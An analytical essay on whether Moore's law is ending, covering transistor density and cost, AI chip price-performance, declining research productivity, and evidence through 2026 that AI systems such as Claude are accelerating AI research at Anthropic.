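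The roadmaps forecast an end to density gains too soon, since density was still rising in 2026 without stacked transistors. They also forecast more shrinking than took place. The gates on N2 are 48 nanometres apart, twice the distance forecast for 2024. Chipmakers saved space in other ways, such as rearranging the wiring and redesigning the cells. The 2023 IRDS forecasts that this will continue, with the area per transistor falling faster than the size of the smallest features.

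Later editions of the IRDS have postponed the smallest features. The IRDS once expected the finest wiring to reach a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres in 2028, but has since moved the date to 2033. It partly attributes such delays to advanced packaging and better circuit layouts, which have made finer wiring less urgent. The dates alone can't show whether manufacturers found an easier alternative or are putting off finer wiring because they cannot yet make it affordably.

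A technology can still arrive after a long delay. EUV lithography appeared on industry roadmaps in 2001 and took nearly two decades to reach volume production. But according to the 2023 IRDS, stacking transistors adds so many critical printing steps that the defect rate of each exposure must fall about tenfold with every node, many times faster than it is falling now.

### A forecast by an optimist, four years later

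In late 2021 a technology blogger argued in detail that Moore's law was far from over, then evaluated that argument four years later.

| Claim in 2021 | Grade four years later |
|---|---|
| Transistor density is keeping up its historical growth | Doubtful: the densest chips had improved by only about 35% |
| Memory has great potential to improve | Sound in principle, but the blogger had underestimated the SRAM stall and overrated new kinds of memory |
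| DRAM has stopped improving | Too pessimistic: it was still doubling about once a decade |
| Stacking could raise effective density by orders of magnitude | Too early to judge |
| Companies could spend far more on chips | Correct |

The blogger conceded the most on density and SRAM, which were central to the original argument, and this eases the concern that people may grade their own forecasts leniently. The density result looked somewhat worse than it was because the comparison started from Apple's M1, which was unusually dense for its year, and ended just before the first N2 chips went on sale. Density had also fallen behind the trend before earlier nodes and then recovered. A full recovery is unlikely this time, because TSMC promises only another 20% by 2028.

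The blogger also drew a lesson from the new memory technologies. In 2021 there were so many candidates that one seemed likely to succeed, but by 2025 little was heard of most of them, and Intel had abandoned the best known, 3D XPoint. More and taller stacks of ordinary DRAM, the least exotic option, helped instead. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Kurzweil's succession premise, because a long list of possible successors to the silicon transistor does not guarantee that any of them will be ready when needed.

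## Cost per transistor and price per calculation

Moore's law concerned cost as well as size. Moore tied his 1965 forecast to "unit cost falling as the number of components per circuit rises", as quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. For decades afterwards, the cost of making a transistor fell by roughly 20 to 30% a year. That decline has at least slowed drastically, and several analysts say it has reversed. Yet the price of a calculation on an AI chip fell by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025.

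### The cost identity

A factory processes whole wafers, so the cost of one transistor depends on the cost of the silicon and on how many transistors fit on it:

cost per transistor = cost per unit of working wafer area / transistors per unit of area

The economist Kenneth Flamm uses this identity in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) to explain the historical decline in cost per transistor. Each new node roughly doubled density, while the cost of processing a square centimetre rose only slowly. When nodes came every three years, cost per transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year. From the mid-1990s they came every two years, which raised the annual decline to 29%. Manufacturers held down the cost per area partly by moving to bigger wafers, most recently around 2002. They expected to move to a larger size again around 2012, but never did.

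Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a semiconductor consultancy, gives an example in *Moore's Law broken?* of how the cost per transistor can stop falling. If the cost per area rises 4% a year, it rises 8.2% over two years (1.04² = 1.0816). If density grows only 7% in that time, each transistor becomes about 1% more expensive (1.0816/1.07 = 1.011).

The 4% in this example is a general inflation rate. If all other prices rose equally fast, the transistor would still become 6.5% cheaper after adjusting for inflation. But Hutcheson considers 4% optimistic because it leaves out the growing complexity of manufacturing. Figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015 support him. They show that its cost per area rose by 7 to 8% a year between 2004 and 2012, and by 14% a year over the next two years. Intel could absorb the earlier increases because its density was growing by about 27% a year. TSMC's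 density is now growing by about 7% a year, so the same increases would cancel the whole gain.

### When the decline stopped

People most often date the end of falling transistor costs to the 28-nanometre node of 2011. An article on the industry site Design & Reuse (2014) argued that chipmakers could still make transistors smaller after that node, but not cheaper. Zvi Or-Bach, who made the same claim in 2014, reports that Milind Shah of Google confirmed it at an engineering conference in 2023. Shah's chart shows the cost of 100 million transistors as flat or rising since 28 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Or-Bach has an interest in the claim because he runs a company that promotes three-dimensional chips as an alternative to shrinking. Google doesn't have that interest, and it knows some of the real prices because it pays manufacturers to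 make its own AI chips.

Good public data are scarce, and foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for others, publish little about their costs. Charts that seem independent can share one source. According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said in a keynote for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's Law that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which had used a model.

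Their customers' behaviour is more informative. Nvidia and AMD complained publicly about costs at the node after 28 nanometres and then skipped it, waiting five years to move their graphics chips to a new process. In 2018 the foundry GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process because most of its customers had no plans to use it.

Intel was the main dissenter. In *Moore's Law*, its manufacturing chief, William Holt (2016), acknowledged that cost per area was rising faster than before, but said that transistor density had also grown unusually fast at 14 nanometres, so cost per transistor had kept falling at its historical rate. Flamm compared charts that Intel showed investors in 2012 and 2015 and found that the company had changed its account of that history.

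| Intel node | First sold | Annual fall in cost per transistor, 2012 chart | Same, 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 32% | 12% |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 18% | 13% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | not shown | 19% |

Intel's 2012 chart showed cost per transistor falling ninefold between the 90- and 22-nanometre nodes, but its 2015 chart showed a less than fourfold fall. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from measuring density on finished chips to using an idealised layout. The change made the decline seem to speed up at 14 nanometres, when the earlier chart had shown it slowing. Intel then expected its 10-nanometre node to cut the cost by a further 21% a year, but the node arrived two years late. Even if cost per transistor fell as much as Intel had forecast, the delay reduced the annual decline to just under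 10%.

Intel and the foundries' customers may both have been right about their own costs. A manufacturer needs a set of masks to print a design, and the set costs the same however many wafers it prints. Flamm cites estimates of $10 million to $18 million for a set at 14 nanometres, compared with at most $700,000 at 130 nanometres in 2001. The newer masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer in a run of 5,000, but $20,000 to $36,000 in a run of 500, which is several times the cost of processing the wafer. Intel sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, so it could profit from a new node that made a smaller company's transistors more expensive.

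The claims about the newest nodes come from consultancies. Ben Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's N5 node and will cost about $11 at A16, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident of the direction than of the exact figure. His firm, Creative Strategies, sells the full analysis, and the model behind it is proprietary. Very large chips are the worst case because they are the most likely to contain a defect. Bajarin attributes much of the increase to factory costs, estimating that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16.

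Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also concludes that cost per area is rising faster than density. He had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, which makes his conclusion more persuasive, though it rests on a consultancy's estimates. There is strong evidence that cost per transistor is no longer falling quickly. Whether it is now flat or rising is less certain, and probably depends on the chip's size and how many the customer orders.

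### What chip prices show

Actual prices offer a partial check on these estimates. A quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010, the last year it covers. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. Flamm reads these and other series as signs that Moore's law was slowing. Prices are weaker evidence than cost data because they also depend on profit margins, and by 2011 three companies sold most of the world's DRAM.

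Economists disagree more sharply about microprocessors. The official American price index for them fell by 6% a year between 2009 and 2013, but Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimate in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that prices actually fell by 42% a year.

The official index follows the price of the same model over time. That worked while Intel cut the price of old chips whenever it released better ones, as it did for every model introduced in 2000 and 2001. After 2009, Intel cut the price of only about a fifth of models within a year. Suppose a chip sells for $300 and stays at $300 when Intel releases one that is 40% faster at the same price. The index records no change, although the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by 29%.

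Byrne and his co-authors instead used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of a chip of constant quality. They measured quality by a chip's scores on standard test programs and used only prices from each model's first year. Flamm used the same Intel price lists but measured quality by technical features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory size. He found that quality-adjusted prices fell just 3.5% a year between late 2010 and mid-2014.

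Flamm argues that a chip's price depends on its production cost as well as its speed, so an index that ignores the features that affect that cost can be badly wrong. In a simulated market where the true price drop was $10, omitting them produced an estimate of $75. He also cites a study by Sawyer and So, who added technical features to a price index based on test scores and found much smaller declines. Byrne and colleagues reply that technical features miss real improvements. Clock speeds stalled after 2004, but test scores still rose by 29% a year until 2013, while list prices of newly released chips drifted down.

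The singularity debate concerns performance per dollar, so test scores are the better measure. But 42% a year is probably too high, because it relies on list prices from the year when a model typically sells in small numbers. A cruder calculation combines the 29% annual rise in test scores with an 11% annual fall in the list prices of new chips, and gives a decline of about 31% a year. Both sides agree that performance itself was improving more slowly. On Flamm's figures, the test scores of Intel's desktop processors rose about 60% a year in the late 1990s and 17 to 25% a year between 2005 and 2016.

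### AI chips since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI measured price-performance for the chips that run most AI. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold by what buyers had paid, adjusted for inflation. The data cover 24 kinds of chip. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. This is faster than Moore's law but much slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil found in 2001.

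Almost all the growth came in the second half of the period. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to 12 quarters that include one big changeover is a weak basis for a forecast. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

A longer comparison further supports the 49% figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip sold from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as much computation. It therefore provides about 37 times as much computation per dollar, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

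These figures use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet. Real programs run more slowly, often because of the memory bottleneck. The prices cover the chip or module but leave out the rest of the server, the network and the electricity. Epoch AI also had to estimate most prices from press reports and executives' statements. It valued Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what those companies pay manufacturers, which makes them look cheap next to Nvidia's. But this hardly affects the trend. From the H100 in early 2023 to the GB300 in late 2025, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips grew by about 48% a year.

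An earlier Epoch AI study found slower progress. Across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar rose about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. Over a decade, that rate gives a 17-fold improvement, compared with 54-fold at 49% a year. The older study gave every model equal weight, including many that nobody used for AI, and counted only 32-bit arithmetic. For 26 chips that AI researchers used, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the difference could be due to chance.

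### Why calculations get cheaper when transistors do not

The price of computing depends on more than the cost of a transistor:

price per unit of performance = cost per transistor × transistors per unit of performance × markup

The markup here means everything else in the price, including memory, packaging, design costs and profit. If the cost per transistor is flat, price-performance can improve only through more performance from each transistor or a lower markup.

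AI models tolerate low-precision arithmetic, so chip designers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8, then 4. Shorter numbers need much smaller multipliers. A multiplier uses 1,024 gates to combine the bits of two 32-bit numbers, but only 256 for 16-bit numbers and 16 for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin performs nearly nine times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16.

Epoch AI's new measure removes much of this effect by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. On a chip like Rubin, the 4-bit figure would still be about twice the 16-bit one. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by using 32-bit performance throughout, but AI companies now do little of their work at that precision. Designers cannot keep lowering precision indefinitely, because two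 more halvings would take them from 4 bits to 1, and models may lose too much accuracy well before then.

**Specialised circuits.** A general-purpose processor uses most of its transistors to fetch instructions, schedule work and store data. Most of the work in AI is multiplying large grids of numbers, so an AI chip can carry out many multiplications for each instruction and devote more of its area to arithmetic. This gain is also limited, because arithmetic can take up no more than the whole chip. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 6,000 transistors, while the H100 has 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even a chip made entirely of multipliers would therefore perform only about 25 times as many operations per transistor in each cycle, and it would have no way to supply the multipliers with numbers.

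**Packaging and larger systems.** Splitting a large chip into smaller pieces reduces the amount of silicon lost to defects. Suppose a wafer has one randomly placed defect for every ten square centimetres. About 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips would have no defects, compared with 82% of chips a quarter of that size. A manufacturer that tested the small chips and joined four good ones would cut the silicon cost by about 45%, before the cost of joining them. Once most of the pieces work, splitting them further saves little. Placing memory closer to the processor, or linking many processors into one system, mainly helps programs get nearer to peak performance. Epoch AI's figures do not capture that benefit, which ends when programs reach the peak.

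Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at around 75%, so the price is about four times the cost of production. If competition eliminated the margin, performance per dollar would rise fourfold, equal to about three and a half years of improvement at 49% a year.

Transistors can improve with each node, but the gains are now modest, at 11 to 14% a year in efficiency for A14. For price-performance to continue growing at 49%, designers would have to keep finding new ways to use transistors that are no longer getting much cheaper.

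## Studies of research effort and its returns

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going for decades by spending more and more on research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is among the skeptics' best evidence that progress gets harder as a field matures. Whether it also counts against an intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can do the extra research.

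### Chip research since 1971

The economists start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) uses Moore's law as the rate of progress, equal to 35% a year with continuous compounding. It estimates an "effective" number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the average wage of highly skilled workers. Laboratory equipment therefore counts as the number of people the same money would have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the rate of progress stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

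Progress stayed exponential only because research effort grew. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, instead of roughly three-million-fold, and their growth would have slowed to 9% a year. This estimate assumes that the difficulty of each advance depends only on how far chips have already come.

The figure of 18 is not exact, because company research budgets pay for new products as well as denser chips, and rival firms often solve the same problem separately. But only an enormous error could turn an 18-fold increase into none. Bloom and his co-authors found a similar pattern across the American economy, where research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A global decline in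 research productivity?*, repeated the analysis with data on Chinese and German firms and also found declines. The decline in research productivity in chips has probably steepened since 2014, because TSMC now plans to raise density by only 7% a year, about a fifth of the 35% in Bloom's figures, and chipmakers have not cut their research by four-fifths to match.

### Innovations per person

Fifteen years earlier, the physicist Jonathan Huebner had reported a much sharper decline in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The bell-shaped curve he fitted to the results peaked in 1873. By his estimate, technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

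Most of the decline comes from the denominator, population. Huebner's fitted curve gives about 21 important innovations a year in 1873 and about 36 in 2000. The annual total kept rising until around 1980, but the population rose faster. Huebner acknowledges that many of the additional people lived in poor countries and had little chance to invent anything. He calculates that dividing by world GDP per head instead would make the twentieth-century decline 2.55 times steeper. A measure that can change this much with the choice of denominator is weak evidence of how hard innovation has become. Bloom's denominator is better because it counts the effort put into research.

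Huebner's list of events is no more reliable. He concedes that the choice of events was subjective, but argues that this does not matter if the compilers applied the same standards throughout. They probably did not, since the list has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner says that dropping such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. But historians may not yet have recognised which recent inventions matter. Kurzweil's milestone chart relies on similar lists and shows the opposite trend.

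To avoid subjective lists, Huebner also counted patents granted to Americans per head of population. This rate peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that it had dropped by half by 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999. It then kept rising, and in 2019 the Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to American inventors, or roughly 510 per million people. No decade in Huebner's chart averaged more than 400. Companies may have begun to patent more of their inventions, but changes in patenting habits could equally explain the earlier fall.

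Modis also expects growth to slow, but according to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), he foresaw a long, slow decline instead of the plunge Huebner predicted. Huebner allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain and not in technology, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again.

### Tests on the whole economy

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed nearly every part of life between 1870 and 1970, and that each could do so only once. He argues that computers and the internet changed a narrower range of activities, mainly entertainment, communication and the handling of information. His evidence is US total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour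 and capital. It grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 0.57% a year between 1970 and 1994. Growth rose to 1.03% a year during the internet boom of 1994 to 2004, then fell to 0.40% over the following decade.

Gordon's figures show that faster computers do not automatically bring faster economic growth, since both slowdowns came while chips were still improving at the full rate of Moore's law. They are weaker evidence about the future. An observer in 1870, for example, could not have predicted electrification from the previous century's growth rates.

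In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus asks what the statistics should look like if a singularity is coming. His answer depends on how easily information can replace labour and other conventional inputs. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), people spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the growth rate of the whole economy gradually rises towards computing's rapid rate of improvement. If it replaces them poorly, spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce, and cheap computing matters less and less.

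*Failed Singularity Model*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which labour stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes.

The shift can be very slow. With the same elasticity, if computing gets 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending rises by only about 2.5% a year. If computing started at 5% of all spending, it would take more than a century to reach half.

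Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model and compared them with the data. By Hanson's count, Nordhaus rejected four of the six in the working paper because the trend ran in the opposite direction. For instance, the model predicted that productivity growth would accelerate, but it was slowing. Nordhaus kept his conclusion in the final version, published in 2021. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion post about the paper, summarizes his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

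These tests work best for a singularity that spreads gradually through the economy. They would be slow to detect one that began inside a few AI laboratories, because a technology shows up in national statistics only once many firms use it well. Nordhaus also finished his work before chatbots were widely used, but more recent evidence still shows no acceleration. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

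### When machines do the research

Bloom's figures count human research effort. If AI systems can do research, effort can grow as fast as companies can run more of these systems or improve them. The important question is then how much progress a given increase in effort produces.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the return to research as the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For chips, Bloom's figures give 35% divided by 7%, or about 5. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, progress in chips would have accelerated, despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. For the American economy, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research effort by more than 4%, a ratio of about a third, so the same feedback would have faded out. Ideas got harder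 to find in both cases, so that alone cannot refute an intelligence explosion. Even in chips, the feedback may well have been too weak to accelerate progress, since doubling the transistors in a computer does not make it twice as good at research.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback in AI. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. On the estimates they use, both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. With that return, AI progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort, which is the p > 1 case of the growth model. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many AI tests, so each point would have to raise research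 effort by about 15%.

They put the actual gain at 9% or less. When Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models improved by roughly 16 points over the same period, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

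This may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and people are only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate they cite suggests for training AI models, a fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

But the threshold may be too high as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the required gain drops from 15% to 7%, and 9% would be enough. The conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable guess from poor data, and they describe it similarly. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and gave the study financial support.

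### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, in which Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of it.

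Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. Anthropic was therefore using its own product for the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. A high automation figure makes Claude look valuable, though it also supports the company's call for slower development.

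Even an accurate figure would not show how much faster research is going. If the tasks that Claude leads had taken 26% of the total time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times faster. Claude's help with the remaining tasks could add to this, but slow steps would still limit the speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes it faster than people can review it.

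Two other assessments from September found no sign of a takeoff. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam pointed out that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had stayed flat.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a later investigation by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its results on 5 November. METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal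 model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, and it weakens the case made by Naam and in the system card. METR was able to examine unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training as late as September or October. The result does not flatly contradict the system card, since its range extends well below a doubling.

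METR is more independent than Anthropic, but it depended on the company for its evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and gave it internal data. Anthropic then redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The productivity figures are weaker still. METR had criticised such evidence in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

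A doubling of speed also may not last. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could produce a temporary "growth spurt" by improving only part of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that step free would double efficiency, but the other step would then prevent any further gain. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks like this at Anthropic, but some may appear only as the easy improvements run out. AI may also improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming, and slowly at most others. Test scores would then rise faster without much effect on the wider economy.

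### Progress per unit of total effort

Faster progress is ambiguous evidence because Anthropic has also put far more machine effort into research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. Bloom's method requires dividing progress by machine and human effort combined.

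Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to add the inputs together, by weighting the growth of each one by its share of spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on computing for experiments and 10% on running AI researchers. In one year it doubles its staff, triples its experiments and runs a hundred times as much AI. Its total effort grows by a factor of

2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 100^0.1 ≈ 3.8

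If the extra research effort made progress 1.9 times as fast, research productivity would have halved. Skeptics would recognise this pattern from the chip industry, where companies sustained progress by paying for ever more research. But if better AI models had supplied most of the extra effort at no added cost, the same numbers would reflect the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, what a laboratory spends on each input, and how much of the growth in effort comes from better models instead of more chips and staff. They would also need several years of this data to see whether progress keeps accelerating when spending does not. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish most of these figures. They found no public data on the amount spent on running AI researchers.

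## How much AI progress depends on Moore's law

Cheaper computing currently contributes less to AI progress than either higher spending or better algorithms. The current slow growth in transistor density therefore doesn't mean that AI progress must soon stall, though some skeptics argue that it does. A better argument for the skeptics is that spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long.

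### Where AI progress comes from

A company can train a better model by getting more computation for each dollar, buying more chips, running them for longer or improving its algorithms. The first three determine training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

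Training compute equals the computation each dollar buys multiplied by the dollars spent. Performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, and the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured rate.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divides the growth up differently. It covers about 500 AI supercomputers and follows the ten most powerful from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips in these machines and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The largest training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year. These three factors multiply to only 3.6, partly because the sample includes government machines, which grew more slowly than company ones. Newer chips also cost more, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than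 performance per chip. The leading machines became 2.5 times as powerful and 1.9 times as expensive each year, so their performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year.

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the size of this effect with the formula

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

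where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models that the same company had trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. This estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

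The same formula gives a rough comparison of all the sources in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a rescaled version of this ability scale. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 points.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.49× | 1.6 |
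| More spending per run, including longer runs | 3.4× | 4.8 |
| Better algorithms | about 6× | 7.1 |
| Total | about 30× | 13.5 |

The index has actually risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The close match is not independent confirmation, because the formula's estimate of algorithmic progress includes any gain that training compute does not explain, such as gains from better training data and from the extra computation that newer "reasoning" models use when answering.

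On these figures, cheaper computing accounts for about an eighth of AI progress. That share would be a quarter if algorithms had not improved at all, and about 7% if they had improved 50-fold a year. Shrinking transistors contributed less, since much of the recent gain in performance per dollar came from chip design and lower-precision arithmetic.

### If spending or chips stopped improving

Training compute grows fivefold a year, while performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. The remaining factor of about 3.4 comes from higher spending, which includes the cost of longer runs. If companies froze both their spending and the length of their runs, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, and its doubling time would rise from about 5 months to about 21.

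If chips stopped getting cheaper but spending kept growing as before, the doubling time of training compute would rise only from about 5 months to about 7. This assumption is harsher than the end of Moore's law, because performance per dollar has kept improving while density has barely grown.

The calculation assumes the two factors are independent, which they are not. Companies buy more chips partly because each generation is better, so a freeze in chip technology would probably change their spending too.

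The measures do not match exactly either. The 49% figure covers all AI chips sold since 2023, while the fivefold growth covers only the leading models since 2020. The 49% figure also weights each operation by its precision, but estimates of training compute usually count every operation equally. Few companies now disclose how much compute they use, so evidence on their leading models has been thin since early 2025. If performance per dollar grows by 33% a year, as it did for older graphics chips, a freeze in spending would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two and a half years.

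### AI capability while density slowed

In the ECI, each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model of ability C should then score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and one with 150 should score 72%. Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so the index can compare old models with new ones that would get nearly everything right on the old tests.

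The best score rose from 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 129 for GPT-4o in May 2024. It then climbed to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. AI progress therefore sped up while transistor density grew much more slowly than it had in the past.

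Slower density growth has already affected AI chips, since Nvidia had to join two pieces of silicon to get most of Blackwell's extra transistors. This counts against a reply the skeptic might make, that the slowdown takes years to affect AI.

Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's task horizons to October 2024. It links both to reasoning models and the new training methods behind them. Ho and colleagues also found the April 2024 break, but their method reported an acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none. A false alarm is less likely because METR's data show a similar change.

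METR measures a model's task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Published horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A correction in March 2026 reduced recent values by up to 20%, which barely affects a trend this steep. METR then reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. So the horizons can no longer show whether progress at the frontier is speeding up or slowing down.

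Individual tests can go out of date even faster. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. On the same day as the September result, Astra reached 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A score can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding software as well as on the model.

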